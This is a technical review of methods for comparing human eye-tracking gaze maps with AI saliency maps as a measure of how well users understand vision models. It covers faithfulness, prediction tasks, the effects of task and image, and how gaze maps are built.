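# Comparing human gaze maps with the features an AI model uses, as a measure of user understanding

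## Gaze maps, saliency maps and what it means to understand a model

Explainable AI research tries to make the behaviour of models understandable to the people who use them. Some researchers in this field use eye trackers to record where people look in an image as they predict what a model will do with it. The researchers then check whether people looked at the parts of the image that drive the model's output. Some have taken a match as a sign that people understand the model.

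Suppose a detector, a model that finds objects in an image and draws a box around each, has already run on a photograph of a busy street. A woman who has not seen the result clicks on every vehicle she expects the detector to find, and on anything she expects it to mistake for a vehicle. She doesn't click on vehicles she thinks it will miss, perhaps a van half hidden by a tree. An eye tracker records where she looks while she decides. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*, gave people a task of this kind. Now suppose the detector relies on the van's wheels to find it, so that covering the wheels makes the box disappear but covering the roof changes nothing. The eye tracker can show whether she looked at the wheels, but it is harder to tell from this what she knows about the detector.

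### Two kinds of map

When people look at a picture, their eyes pause on one spot for a fraction of a second, then jump to another. Each pause is called a fixation, and viewers pick up most visual detail during fixations. To make a gaze map, researchers collect the fixations of one or more viewers on an image and turn each into a blurred spot, so that the map is brightest where people looked most.

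A saliency map can look just like a gaze map, but it comes from a model. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) defines it as a map that gives every pixel a value for how much that pixel matters to the model's output. These values are estimates that depend on the method, so a user may get different accounts of what mattered in the same picture. *HSI* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) compared three methods for image classifiers, which are models that name the main object in a picture. Guided Backpropagation traces the output back through the network and mostly picks out edges. Grad-CAM does its calculation at the network's last convolutional layer and marks broader regions. RISE repeatedly hides random parts of the image, records the model's output each time, and produces a smooth map with some stray noise.

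The terms for gaze maps are inconsistent and can be ambiguous. Yang and colleagues call theirs "human saliency maps", while many other papers use "human attention maps". In machine learning, "attention" also means a set of weights that some networks compute when they combine the parts of an input. A paper that compares human attention with model attention may therefore be comparing fixations with either those weights or a saliency map.

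### Faithfulness and similarity

An explanation of a model can be good in two separate ways. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They thought it dangerous to confuse the two. Their example is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that sounds right but has little to do with how the model made the prediction. They also argued that faithfulness comes in degrees, a view that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts.

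*Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) scored a saliency map's plausibility by its similarity to a gaze map. It scored faithfulness by deleting or restoring the parts of the image that the map ranked highest and recording how the model's performance changed. Deletion and restoration work on any map, so researchers can test a gaze map the same way.

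A researcher can therefore test a gaze map for faithfulness or for similarity to a saliency map. A faithful gaze map marks the parts of the image that change the model's output, so to test this she has to run the model again on images with parts missing. To test similarity, she needs only the two maps and a formula for comparing them.

A match between a user's gaze map and a saliency map doesn't show that the user understands the model if the saliency map is itself a poor guide to the model. Liu and colleagues found that, for object detectors, saliency maps from existing gradient-based methods were generally less faithful than the gaze maps of people searching for vehicles. A gaze map that matched one of those saliency maps perfectly would therefore have been a worse guide to the detector than the gaze maps they had. They then trained a method to produce saliency maps that looked more like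 human gaze. The new maps were more faithful for detectors but less faithful for image classifiers. Resemblance to human gaze therefore has no fixed relation to faithfulness, and anyone who wants to infer one from the other has to check the relation for the kind of model they are studying.

A similarity score can also be high for a map that singles out almost nothing. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) compared the gaze of 49 people with the internal attention weights of four captioning models on 200 images. The best-matching model reached about 89% of the human ceiling, which is how well some viewers' gaze predicts other viewers' gaze on the same image. Yet it spread its weights almost evenly across about 195 of 196 image patches, while people concentrated on roughly 18 to 26. The score depended on how each map ranked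 the parts of the image, so tiny differences in weight were enough to produce a high score.

### Understanding as prediction

Nothing described so far requires the viewer to understand anything. *Roadmap of Designing Cognitive Metrics for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Hsiao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a user's understanding as a mental model, the person's internal representation of the system. Researchers cannot inspect a mental model directly, so they test what it enables the person to do, and the usual test is prediction.

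Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, described two tests. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and states the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says what must change for the model to give a different one. Hase and Bansal, in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), changed the counterfactual test by showing people an altered input and asking what the model would do with it. Both versions are still in use. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) follows Hase and Bansal's definition, while *Rules or Weights?* (2026) counts a counterfactual as successful if it changes the model's output. Research on gaze uses the Hase and Bansal version, and "counterfactual simulation" has that meaning from here on.

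The right answer in these tests is whatever the model outputs, including its mistakes. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) used a model that answered questions about pictures and got 62.2% of them right, against 83.3% for people. Asked the colour of a banana, it often ignored the image and answered "yellow". A person who understands this model predicts "yellow" for a green banana too. A newcomer is more likely to assume that the AI will judge a case as they would themselves (belief projection). Seeing fifty examples of the model's behaviour improved people's predictions, but seeing maps of its attention did not.

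Qi and colleagues divide understanding into three levels, which can be illustrated with the street photograph. Feature-level understanding is knowing which features matter to the model, such as "cover the wheels and it will no longer detect the van." Instance-level understanding is knowing what the model will do on one input, such as "it will find the bus and overlook the van." This requires telling the detector's hits (objects it finds) from its misses (objects it overlooks) and foreseeing its false alarms (detections where no such object exists). System-level understanding is knowing how well the model performs overall, such as "it finds about two vehicles in three." Counterfactual simulation tests the feature level, and forward simulation tests the instance level. Researchers can assess the system level by adding up a person's predictions over many images.

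Better understanding at one level does not necessarily carry over to another. Qi and colleagues cite a 2020 study of image classifiers by Alqaraawi and others, in which saliency maps helped people notice which features a model was sensitive to but did little to improve their predictions on new images. A gaze map marks places in an image, so it is clearly relevant to which features a person thinks are important. Its relevance to system-level understanding is much less clear, because no spot in a street photograph shows how often a detector fails.

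### From judging explanations to judging users

Asking people is the easiest way to find out whether they understand a model, but their answers are unreliable. Hsiao and colleagues give two general reasons. The first is that people change their answers to look good, for example by exaggerating how much they intend to donate to charity. The second is that people are unaware of much of their mental activity. For example, some patients with damage to the visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess better than chance where an object is within it. Ratings of explanations have a similar weakness. Hase and Bansal did not find that people's ratings of an explanation predicted how much it helped them predict the model's behaviour.

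Simulation tests avoid self-report, but every question interrupts the user's task. Eye tracking runs in the background while the person works, which is why Qi and colleagues proposed using eye movements as an objective way to monitor understanding. The recording is objective in the sense that users don't have to give an opinion of their own state of mind, but that doesn't establish that it measures understanding.

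As evidence that gaze might reflect understanding, Qi and colleagues cite work by Zheng and others on multimedia lessons, where learners who kept their gaze near the middle of the screen understood the lessons better. So gaze can carry information about comprehension. But the finding is about central gaze, and it doesn't directly support the idea that people who understand a model look at the features it uses.

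That idea has a different origin, in comparisons unrelated to users. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) asked whether people and neural networks rely on the same regions to answer a question about a picture. Without an eye tracker, they had about 800 online workers rub parts of a blurred image with the mouse to sharpen them, and used the rubbed areas as the human map. The best model's attention map correlated with the human maps at 0.26, compared with 0.62 between two people's maps for the same question. Researchers still make this comparison, now with recorded gaze. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) applies it to three families of vision model.

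Hsiao and colleagues then proposed in their roadmap that gaze could be used to judge explanations. They reasoned that a saliency map is a poor explanation if it highlights regions other than those that interested the user. Yang and colleagues built a benchmark on this principle from the eye movements of 62 people who were explaining why a picture deserved its label. They kept only the viewers whose gaze ranged widely, because those viewers had written better explanations. All this work used human gaze as the standard for judging saliency maps.

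Qi and colleagues reversed the roles by taking the detector as the standard and scoring people's gaze by its faithfulness to the detector. Janet Hsiao, a psychologist in Hong Kong, co-wrote the roadmap, the benchmark, Liu and colleagues' study and this one, so the reversal happened within a single line of research. A good match now counts in favor of the viewer rather than the explanation. But the viewer may not have learned anything, because a detector that happens to rely on what everyone looks at will produce a high score anyway.

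Other recent work on users treats gaze and understanding as separate variables. *When recommendations are explainable* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment on a recommender system, treats visual attention as a possible link between the explanation people receive and the understanding they reach.

### Four claims behind a gaze score

A researcher who treats a high gaze score as a sign of understanding has to accept four claims, each of which can be false even if the earlier ones are true.

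1. The gaze map is accurate. It shows where viewers looked while they were predicting the model, without serious distortion from the eye tracker, the smoothing or the pooling of different people.
2. The score is valid. When researchers cover the parts people looked at and the model's confidence falls, it falls because those parts mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg note that tests of this sort assume that the parts of an input contribute independently. If either the wheels or the windscreen is enough for the detector to find a van, covering one of them alone will make it look unimportant.
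3. The score exceeds what anyone would get. People asked about cars look at cars, and a naive viewer, who has seen nothing of the model's behaviour or explanations, will do so as well. Even a map that ignores the picture can do respectably: in Das and colleagues' data, an artificial map that marked only the centre of the image correlated with the human maps at 0.46, well above the best model's 0.26.
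4. The score varies with understanding. It is higher in people who predict the model better, and it rises as they learn.

The fourth claim would make gaze a measure of understanding, but even the direction of the relationship is uncertain. The roadmap suggests that users who have learnt what a system is sensitive to may spend less time looking at the features that earlier saliency maps highlighted, presumably because a glance is now enough. If so, a gaze map weighted by viewing time could become less faithful as users' understanding improved. In the vehicle-detector experiment, people's predictions improved in some respects after training, but the faithfulness of their gaze maps did not detectably change.

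## Choosing what viewers are asked to do and which images they see

A gaze map can be evidence of someone's understanding of a model only if they were thinking about the model while they looked. Much of the gaze data that researchers have compared with saliency maps comes from people doing something else, such as naming an object, searching for one or explaining a label. People look at different places in each of these tasks, so the instruction partly determines how closely their gaze matches a saliency map, even if they know nothing about the model. The images also affect the match, and the same instruction can have different effects on different images.

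### One picture, several instructions

Yarbus (1967) showed that observers' eye movements over the same painting differed substantially depending on whether they were estimating the ages of the people in it, trying to remember what those people wore, or simply looking. Zhang (2026) recounts this demonstration in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* and shows roughly how much the instruction can change a similarity score. The study used two existing sets of eye-movement recordings on the same 4,887 photographs. In one, ten people searched for a named object, such as a clock or a sink, and pressed a key once they decided whether it was there. In the other, ten different people looked at each picture for five seconds to prepare for a memory test.

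Zhang then asked Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both images and text, to list the points it would examine when searching, and smoothed those points into a map. On pictures that contained the object, the map correlated at 0.73 with the gaze of people searching and at 0.15 with the gaze of people memorising. The model's map was the same in both comparisons, so the difference reflects the instruction given to viewers. A researcher who had only the memory-test recordings would have concluded that people and the model had little in common. On pictures without the object, the gap was smaller, at 0.45 for searching and 0.19 for memorising. These maps come from the model's answers about where to look and are not saliency maps, so the study provides no evidence about what drives a model's output.

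Part of that effect comes from viewing time, because people searching for an object that was there made only two or three fixations on average, while the others had to keep looking for five seconds. Search gaze is also more predictable. *DeepGaze3.5-VL* (2026) describes a model trained to predict where people look next, and scores it by information gain, which is how much better it predicts fixations than a simple baseline. The gain was 3.27 bits per fixation for search and 2.15 for free viewing of the same set of photographs. The model predicted that search gaze would gather near the target from the first fixation.

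*Why We Look Where We Look* (2026) argues that people who are given no task still try to understand the scene, so free viewing is not a neutral condition. Its model chose fixations that helped it understand a scene, and these landed on many of the things people look at, including other people, text, and objects that someone in the picture is holding or looking at. Human viewers looked at faces even more than the model did, so understanding the scene may not be their only aim. Someone freely viewing a street photograph will therefore look at pedestrians and shop signs, whether or not a vehicle detector uses them.

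The order in which viewers see the picture and the question can also matter. *HumanVQA* (2026) recorded gaze by webcam while people answered questions about pictures. In its examples, gaze spread widely when the picture came first and gathered on the relevant regions when the question came first. Saliency maps were similarly diffuse for two models that encode picture and text separately and then compare them, and concentrated for two models that write out an answer word by word. A researcher could therefore make human gaze more closely resemble the maps of either type of model by changing the order. Each gaze map averaged only three to five people, so these examples illustrate the effect more than they measure it.

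### Classifying a picture and explaining its label

It isn't obvious whether to compare a classifier's saliency maps with the gaze of people classifying images or of people explaining the labels. Qi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation strategies in humans versus current explainable artificial intelligence*, recorded both kinds of gaze from the same 62 people. They first saw 160 pictures from 20 everyday categories, such as brooms, lemons and zebras, and named each object aloud as soon as they recognised it. Then they saw the pictures again with the correct labels and typed an explanation of why each label fitted, as if writing for someone with no knowledge of the category, such as a very young child.

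For each person and picture, the researchers fitted a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that here describes which regions the person looked at and how they moved between them. The people fell into two groups, a focused group that kept to a small part of the picture and an explorative group that looked at more of it. People were much more explorative when they explained than when they classified, by about one and a half standard deviations (d = 1.53). The researchers give a plausible reason, which is that someone classifying can stop at the first sufficient evidence, while someone explaining wants everything relevant. More surprisingly, a person's place on the focused-explorative scale in one task did not significantly predict their place in the other (r = 0.16). So researchers can't assume that someone's gaze while classifying pictures shows how that person would look at them when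 explaining, let alone when predicting what an AI will do.

Qi, Zheng and colleagues then compared pooled gaze maps with saliency maps for ResNet-50, an image classifier. The saliency maps came from Grad-CAM, RISE, and a version of RISE that corrects for uneven coverage by its random masks. Corrected RISE came closest to human gaze, followed by RISE and then Grad-CAM. All three matched the explanation gaze better than the classification gaze, and matched the gaze of the explorative explainers best. The researchers took this to mean that saliency maps highlight every feature relevant to the model's decision, much as a person does when explaining.

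Longer viewing time may also explain why saliency maps matched gaze better when people explained their answers. People named the objects in about one second, which leaves time for only a few fixations, while typing an explanation takes far longer. The explanation gaze maps therefore probably contain more fixations spread over a wider area, and a saliency map that covers most of an object will overlap more with a wide gaze map, whatever the reason for its width. This fits the results of one of the study's controls, which compared the explorative explainers' gaze with object outlines drawn by people. The outlines matched the gaze better than Grad-CAM did and about as well as RISE did, and only corrected RISE matched it better. The outlines contain no information about ResNet-50, so Grad-CAM and RISE may resemble human gaze mainly because the saliency and gaze maps both cover the object.

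The explainers' gaze also differed because they were writing different kinds of explanation. Computer vision experts rated the explorative explainers' texts higher as teaching material (4.4 against 3.7 out of 7), while readers who couldn't see the picture guessed its label correctly more often from the focused explainers' texts (63% against 53%). Understanding doesn't account for the difference in gaze, since all the explainers presumably knew what a zebra was. They also learned nothing about ResNet-50 from the task, so a close match between their gaze and its saliency maps can't have come from understanding the model.

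### Search, passive viewing and the layers of a detector

Researchers can also use the effect of task on gaze to study what a model's layers represent. In *Demystify Deep-learning AI for Object Detection using Human Attention Data*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) reasoned that people use different information in different tasks, so if the saliency map from one layer of a detector resembles gaze during search, that layer may hold the kind of information people use to search. They studied YOLOv5s, a small, fast detector. Its earlier layers (the backbone) extract features from the image, and its later layers (the neck) combine features at several scales before the final predictions.

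In the first experiment, 59 people searched everyday photographs for all objects of a named class. They later explained why one marked object in each photograph belonged to its class. Another 59 people looked at each photograph for five seconds and rated how much they liked it. The analysis used the 144 photographs (of 160) on which the detector succeeded. Saliency maps from the detector's neck correlated clearly better with gaze during search than maps from its backbone did (0.362 versus 0.298). For passive viewing, the backbone maps had the higher correlation (0.208 versus 0.192), but the difference fell just short of significance.

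The paper's summary is that the neck resembles search and the backbone resembles passive viewing. The claim about the neck is well supported on these photographs. The claim about the backbone rests only on a trend and holds only relative to the neck, since the backbone's maps were closer to search gaze (0.298) than to passive gaze (0.208).

The pattern for search did not hold in a second experiment, in which 79 people with driving licences searched driving scenes for vehicles or for people and YOLOv5s was retrained on such scenes. Search gaze matched the neck and the backbone about equally (0.459 and 0.456 for vehicles, 0.406 and 0.392 for people). Explanation gaze, which had shown no reliable difference on the everyday photographs, matched the neck clearly better than the backbone (0.579 against 0.521 for vehicles, 0.595 against 0.516 for people). Zhang and colleagues suggest that people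 explain differently when there is only one category to detect and the targets are partly hidden or badly lit. They may be right, but then neither search gaze nor explanation gaze has a fixed relation to a given part of a model. A researcher who chose the layer, the task and the images after seeing the scores could probably find a good match somewhere.

### The kind of picture

Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, varied the task and the type of picture together. Their model was ResNet-152, a convolutional network (an image model that builds up features by passing small filters over the picture) trained to recognise scenes. Twenty-five people sorted 60 pictures into six categories. Recognising a lighthouse or windmill depends on a single object, an office or dining room on an arrangement of objects, and a desert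 or wheat field on the overall look of the scene.

Each participant went through the pictures three times. In the first round, they pressed a key for the category while the eye tracker recorded their spontaneous gaze. In the second, they also had to look deliberately at the areas that mattered most for their decision. In the third, they drew a line around the relevant area with the mouse. The researchers made a Grad-CAM map for each picture, kept the top 5% of every map by area, and calculated what fraction of that area the human and Grad-CAM maps shared. Two randomly placed areas of this size would share about 0.05 of their area.

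Averaged over the three tasks, the overlap was 0.43 for single objects, 0.26 for indoor scenes and 0.11 for landscapes. So the type of picture alone changed the score by a factor of about four, with the same people, network and saliency method. The effect of the task depended on the picture:

- **Single objects:** drawings overlapped most with Grad-CAM (0.53), ahead of spontaneous gaze (0.40) and deliberate gaze (0.37).
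- **Indoor scenes:** spontaneous gaze overlapped least (0.20), and deliberate gaze (0.28) and drawings (0.31) did better.
- **Landscapes:** no task did well. Both kinds of gaze reached 0.13 and drawings 0.06, which is about chance.

Some of the mismatch came from viewing habits that have little to do with the category. Viewers looked at boats near lighthouses, and they looked towards the middle of a landscape even when nothing informative was there. Some also came from Grad-CAM, which tended to mark the lower part of a lighthouse or windmill, while people looked at the more distinctive upper part. Asking viewers to gaze deliberately made little difference, since the maps from the two gaze tasks overlapped at 0.55, about twice as much as either did with Grad-CAM. But the order of the rounds was fixed, so people may partly have returned to places they remembered.

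Asking people to draw around the areas they use avoids recording stray glances, but the drawings are still an imprecise record of what people use. Combined across people, the outlined areas covered 74% of an indoor scene on average, compared with 19% for the areas people looked at spontaneously. In an office scene, some people outlined a computer screen and others outlined nearly the whole office. When there is no obvious object to outline, people seem unsure what they rely on, or at least how to show it.

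This study used only six categories, and its labels for image types were coarse. Results for dining rooms resembled those for single objects, because the table held people's attention, while results for offices resembled those for landscapes. The effect of image type also disappeared when Müller and colleagues correlated the whole maps instead of comparing the top 5%. They computed each Grad-CAM map for the correct category even when the network had chosen another, so a lighthouse that the network classified as an oil rig still got a lighthouse map. That is reasonable for comparing how people and networks recognise lighthouses, but studying whether people can predict a network requires the map for the output it gave.

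The subject of a picture affects how people look at it, even when every picture shows a single object. Qi, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that gaze was more explorative for natural categories such as lemons and snails than for artificial ones such as brooms and laptops (d = 1.15). Their paper, *Individual differences in explanation strategies for image classification*, is an earlier report on the explanation task from the same 62 people. If a researcher shows viewers more animals after training than before, their gaze will probably spread out even if they have learned nothing.

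Whether the model succeeds on the pictures matters as much as what they show. If every photograph has one large bus in the middle and the detector always finds it, viewers will predict every output correctly without knowing anything about the detector, and their gaze may score well too. Zhang and colleagues kept only the pictures on which YOLOv5s succeeded, which was reasonable because they wanted to compare two ways of detecting the same object. In a test of users, the same rule would remove the cases in which a viewer who understands the model would make a different prediction from one who simply reports what is in the picture.

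*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), by Yang, Folke and Shafto, shows how to include pictures that the model gets wrong. Participants saw 89 pictures and chose which of two labels an image classifier had given each one. When the classifier had been wrong, the two options were the true label and the classifier's mistake, so participants who projected their own beliefs onto the classifier would choose the true label and fail. The experiment did not track gaze, but an eye-tracking study could select its pictures in the same way. A stricter selection would use pictures in which people and the model rely on different cues, so that even pictures the model gets right could show which participants had learned something.

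### Asking about the model

In the earlier example of the detector and the half-hidden van, a free viewer may never look at the van. Someone naming the scene can say "street" and stop looking, while someone searching for vehicles will look at the van because it is a vehicle. An explainer might look at its wheels and windscreen because she would point those out to a child. All four can do their tasks perfectly without knowing that the detector exists, so their gaze can show what interests them or what they rely on, but not what they believe about the detector.

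In forward and counterfactual simulation, viewers answer questions about the detector, and their answers can be right or wrong. Gaze during these tasks is therefore relevant, but it isn't a direct record of belief. To predict which vehicles the detector will find, a viewer must first find them herself, so much of her gaze will be ordinary search. She may then decide that the detector will miss the van without looking at it again, or she may look at the van longer than at anything else because it is a hard case. The gaze map marks the van either way. Only her click, or the lack of one, shows whether she expects the detector to find it, so gaze from forward simulation has to be read together with the answers.

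Another problem is belief projection, in which viewers assume the AI shares their beliefs. Yang, Folke and Shafto found this to be typical, as Qi and colleagues note in their vehicle-detector paper. A viewer who projects is just classifying the image herself, so she will presumably look where she normally would for that task. It helps to have the same people also do the ordinary classification task, so the researcher can see whether asking about the AI changes their gaze.

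The weakness of counterfactual simulation is that the question reveals which part to look at. If the researcher covers a van's wheels and asks whether the detector would still find the van, the viewer will look at the covered wheels to understand the question, even if she has never thought of wheels as important.

Clicking causes a similar problem in any task, since people look at the place they are about to click. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by analysing only the gaze before viewers pressed a key to signal that they had finished searching. The viewers then marked the objects from memory on a blank screen. Because people can hold only about three to five locations in memory, the driving scenes could contain no more than four targets.

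### Boxes, labels and other markings

Prediction tasks often need something drawn on the picture, if only to show which object the question is about. A bright box will probably draw the eye whatever the viewer believes about the model, because it has sharp edges and strong colour and marks its contents as important. Text is likely to do the same, because people readily look at text in ordinary scenes. None of the experiments in this section showed viewers the same picture with and without a box under the same instruction, so the size of the effect is unknown.

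In the explanation task of the detector-layer study, a blue box marked the object that viewers had to explain, and the researchers computed the saliency map for that same object. The box may have drawn gaze to the region where the saliency map was already strongest. In the driving scenes, explanation gaze with the box matched the detector better (0.52 to 0.60) than search gaze without it (0.39 to 0.46). On the everyday photographs, explanation gaze matched less well (0.28 and 0.29) than search gaze (0.30 and 0.36). The instruction, the box and the saliency method all differed between the two tasks, so we can't tell from these numbers how much the box contributed.

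In forward simulation, the risk is that boxes around every real vehicle, as in the experiment by Qi and colleagues, may draw gaze towards vehicles the detector missed as well as those it found. They may also draw gaze away from unboxed objects that the detector mistook for vehicles.

Text beside the picture is easier to handle than text inside it. In the explanation task of Qi, Zheng and colleagues, the screen showed a label and a typing box along with the picture, and some people spent much more time looking at the typing box than others did. The researchers made everyone look at the label's position before the picture appeared, then excluded fixations outside the picture. Excluding fixations doesn't work for a label printed across a vehicle, because nobody can tell whether a viewer was looking at the word or the vehicle.

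The simplest solution is to give viewers the information before they see the picture. In the search task on everyday photographs, Zhang and colleagues displayed the name of the target for one second and then showed the photograph unmarked. If the question is about one of several objects, a box may be unavoidable. The researcher can then show the same marked pictures to naive viewers, so that the box draws the gaze of both groups.

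| Task | What the gaze mainly reflects | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Free viewing | What interests the viewer in the scene | Faces, people and text attract gaze whatever the model uses |
| Classification | What the viewer needs for their own decision | Viewers finish in about a second, after few fixations |
| Search | Where the viewer expects and finds the target | Gaze can match the model without any knowledge of it |
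| Explaining a label | What the viewer would point out to someone else | Wide gaze overlaps with any map that covers the object |
| Forward simulation | Which objects the viewer considers when predicting the output | Viewers judge for themselves instead of for the model, and boxes steer their gaze |
| Counterfactual simulation | Which parts the viewer checks when judging a change | The question itself directs gaze to the altered part |

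## Recording eye movements and building a group gaze map

After choosing a task and pictures, a researcher has to turn each viewer's raw eye recording into a map. The recording is a list of screen positions, often hundreds per second. The conversion involves several choices that can move the map's bright areas but are unrelated to what the viewers understand.

### From screen positions to fixations

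To calibrate the tracker, researchers ask the viewer to look at dots in known positions so that the software can relate the appearance of her eyes to places on the screen. Qi and colleagues used nine dots. Before each picture, viewers also looked at the centre of the screen so that the researchers could check for drift, a loss of accuracy that builds up as people shift in their seats. If the recorded position was off by more than 1° of visual angle, the researchers recalibrated. A degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length, and on their screen it covered about 34 pixels of a 1024-pixel-wide picture. An error just under the limit could cause a glance at one distant car to be recorded on the car next to it.

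Some newer equipment needs no calibration but has other sources of error. Wang and Vallejo (2026), in *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, used eye-tracking glasses with a camera that films the wearer's view. To locate the picture in the footage, they marked two corners of the monitor on one frame from the middle of each ten-second viewing and used those positions for all ten seconds. If a viewer turned her head during that time, her recorded gaze shifted on the picture even if her eyes stayed on the same spot.

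Next, software separates fixations from saccades, the jumps between them, usually by how fast the eye is moving. *Idiosyncratic Eye‐Movement Patterns to Faces Are Associated With Differences in Neural Processing* used a common tracker's default settings, with thresholds of 30° per second for speed, 8000° per second squared for acceleration and 0.15° for distance moved. *Idiosyncratic fixation patterns generalize across dynamic and static facial expression recognition* used an algorithm that adapts the speed threshold to each recording. Wang and Vallejo skipped this step and plotted every valid gaze position, so their maps include some places the eyes only passed over.

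### Weighting fixations and handling the first one

*Vision toolkit part 3. Scanpaths and derived representations for gaze behavior characterization* (Laborde, Roques and colleagues, 2026) describes four kinds of gaze map. The first counts fixations, and the second weights them by duration. If a viewer looks at a bus five times for a fifth of a second each, then at a half-hidden van once for a full second, the first map makes the bus five times as bright as the van, while the second makes them equally bright. The third divides each viewer's looking times by that viewer's total, so that slow viewers don't dominate. The fourth shows the percentage of viewers who looked at each place.

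Whether a gaze map counts fixations or weights them by duration matters if understanding changes how long people look. Someone who has learned that a detector relies on wheels might check them just as often but more briefly, which would change her duration map but not her count map. Qi and colleagues don't mention weighting by duration.

Researchers must decide separately how to treat the first fixation. In their experiment the picture appeared only once the viewer was looking steadily at the centre, so the procedure placed everyone's first fixation there. These first fixations make up a tenth of the total if each viewer makes ten, and a third if each makes three. That may be enough to make the centre the brightest place on the map. In a driving scene the centre is often where the road meets the horizon and distant vehicles appear, so the forced fixations could improve the map's score even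 if no viewer chose to look there.

Dropping the first fixation solves this but loses some information, because people can grasp the gist of a scene at a glance. A better solution is to have viewers start by looking outside the picture. In the classification task whose gaze data Liu and colleagues used, viewers looked at a cross in the upper left corner of the screen for at least a quarter of a second before the picture appeared on the right. They therefore chose where in the picture to look first.

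### The formula

The researcher now places a Gaussian, a round spot that fades smoothly from its centre, on every remaining fixation and adds up the spots:

$$M(x,y)=\sum_{v}\sum_{i} w_{vi}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x_{vi})^2+(y-y_{vi})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $M(x,y)$ is the brightness of the map at pixel $(x,y)$, and $(x_{vi},y_{vi})$ is the position of viewer $v$'s $i$-th fixation. The weight $w_{vi}$ is 1 in a count map and the fixation's duration in a duration map. The standard deviation $\sigma$ sets the width of the spot, or kernel.

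*Object category understanding via eye fixations on freehand sketches* (2017) gives a duration-weighted version of the formula and sets the standard deviation at 1°, or about 36 pixels. But its printed formula has $\sigma^2$ where the standard one has $2\sigma^2$, so programming it as printed produces a spot with a standard deviation of about 25 pixels, or 0.7°.

The last step is to normalise the map, for example by dividing by its highest value so that it runs from 0 to 1. Doing this once to the finished map doesn't change the ranking of the pixels, so it can't affect a test that removes parts of the image in ranked order. Normalising each viewer's map before pooling can change the ranking. Wang and Vallejo scaled each of their ten viewers' maps to run from 0 to 1 and then averaged them. This gives more weight to viewers who look around a lot, because ten fixations in separate places contribute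 ten full-strength spots, while ten fixations on the same spot contribute only one. Dividing each viewer's map by its sum instead gives every viewer the same total weight.

### How wide to make the spots

*Benchmark 3D eye-tracking dataset for visual saliency prediction on stereoscopic 3D video* (2018) explains that researchers blur fixations because the tracker's measurements are slightly off and because people see sharply only near the point they are looking at. Both the tracker's error and the area of sharp vision are measured in visual angle, so researchers usually choose a blur width in degrees (Laborde and colleagues give 1° or 2° as typical) and convert it to pixels.

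Liu and colleagues showed driving scenes that were 1024 pixels wide and spanned 34.2°, or about 30 pixels per degree, so their 30-pixel kernel was 1° wide. Qi and colleagues used the same kernel on pictures with the same number of pixels, but theirs spanned 29.99°, or about 34 pixels per degree. Their kernel was therefore about 0.88° wide, which they reasonably round to 1°.

A larger discrepancy appears between two tasks that used the same display. Liu and colleagues give 21 pixels as 1° for their image-classification gaze data, while Yang and colleagues give 21 pixels as 0.5° for the explanation task. The screen was 255 mm and 1024 pixels wide, and viewers sat 60 cm away, so 1° covers 42 pixels and 0.5° is the correct figure. Readers can catch such an error only if the paper reports the screen size and viewing distance as well as the kernel.

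A kernel that is too wide gives credit to places nobody looked at. Suppose a van's wheels are 60 pixels apart in the picture, and a viewer fixates each wheel once and never looks at the door halfway between them. If each spot has a height of 1 at its centre, the formula gives these brightnesses:

| Kernel (standard deviation) | Either wheel | Door between the wheels |
|---|---|---|
| 15 pixels | 1.00 | 0.27 |
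| 30 pixels | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| 60 pixels | 1.61 | 1.76 |

With the 30-pixel kernel, the door is already brighter than the wheels on the map. If a researcher then covers parts of the image in the order the map ranks them, the door is covered first. For a detector that relies on wheels, the map would make this viewer's gaze seem a worse match than it was.

A narrower kernel would separate the wheels, but the tracker's errors would then look like real differences in gaze. Showing vehicles larger on the screen is a better solution, particularly for measuring feature-level understanding. In the counterfactual questions of Qi and colleagues, the patch that hid part of a vehicle was a quarter as wide as the box around the vehicle. For any vehicle less than 120 pixels wide, the patch was narrower than the kernel's standard deviation, so the hidden part and its neighbours could barely be told apart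 on the gaze map.

### How many viewers a map needs

One person's gaze map predicts another's poorly. In *Digit-tracking as a new tactile interface for visual perception analysis*, Lio, Fadda and colleagues (2019) recorded people's gaze as they looked freely at pictures for four seconds each. The maps of two individuals typically correlated at only 0.44. Pooling viewers averages out many of these differences. With seven viewers, most maps were stable, meaning that adding one more viewer changed less than 5% of the variance.

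That criterion is fairly lenient, because an eighth viewer supplies only an eighth of the map and can't change it much. Split-half agreement is a stricter check. The researcher divides the viewers at random into two halves, builds a map from each, correlates the two maps, and averages the correlation over many random divisions. Each map uses only half the viewers, so the correlation $r$ understates the reliability of the full map. The Spearman–Brown formula, $2r/(1+r)$, corrects for this. A split-half correlation of 0.80 implies a reliability of about 0.89 for the full map.

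The general form of the formula, $kr/(1+(k-1)r)$, estimates the reliability of a map from $k$ viewers when single viewers' maps correlate at $r$. If $r$ is 0.44, the estimated reliability is about 0.80 for five viewers, 0.85 for seven and 0.93 for seventeen. These are rough figures for free viewing. People predicting what a detector will do may agree more or less, so each study should calculate its own.

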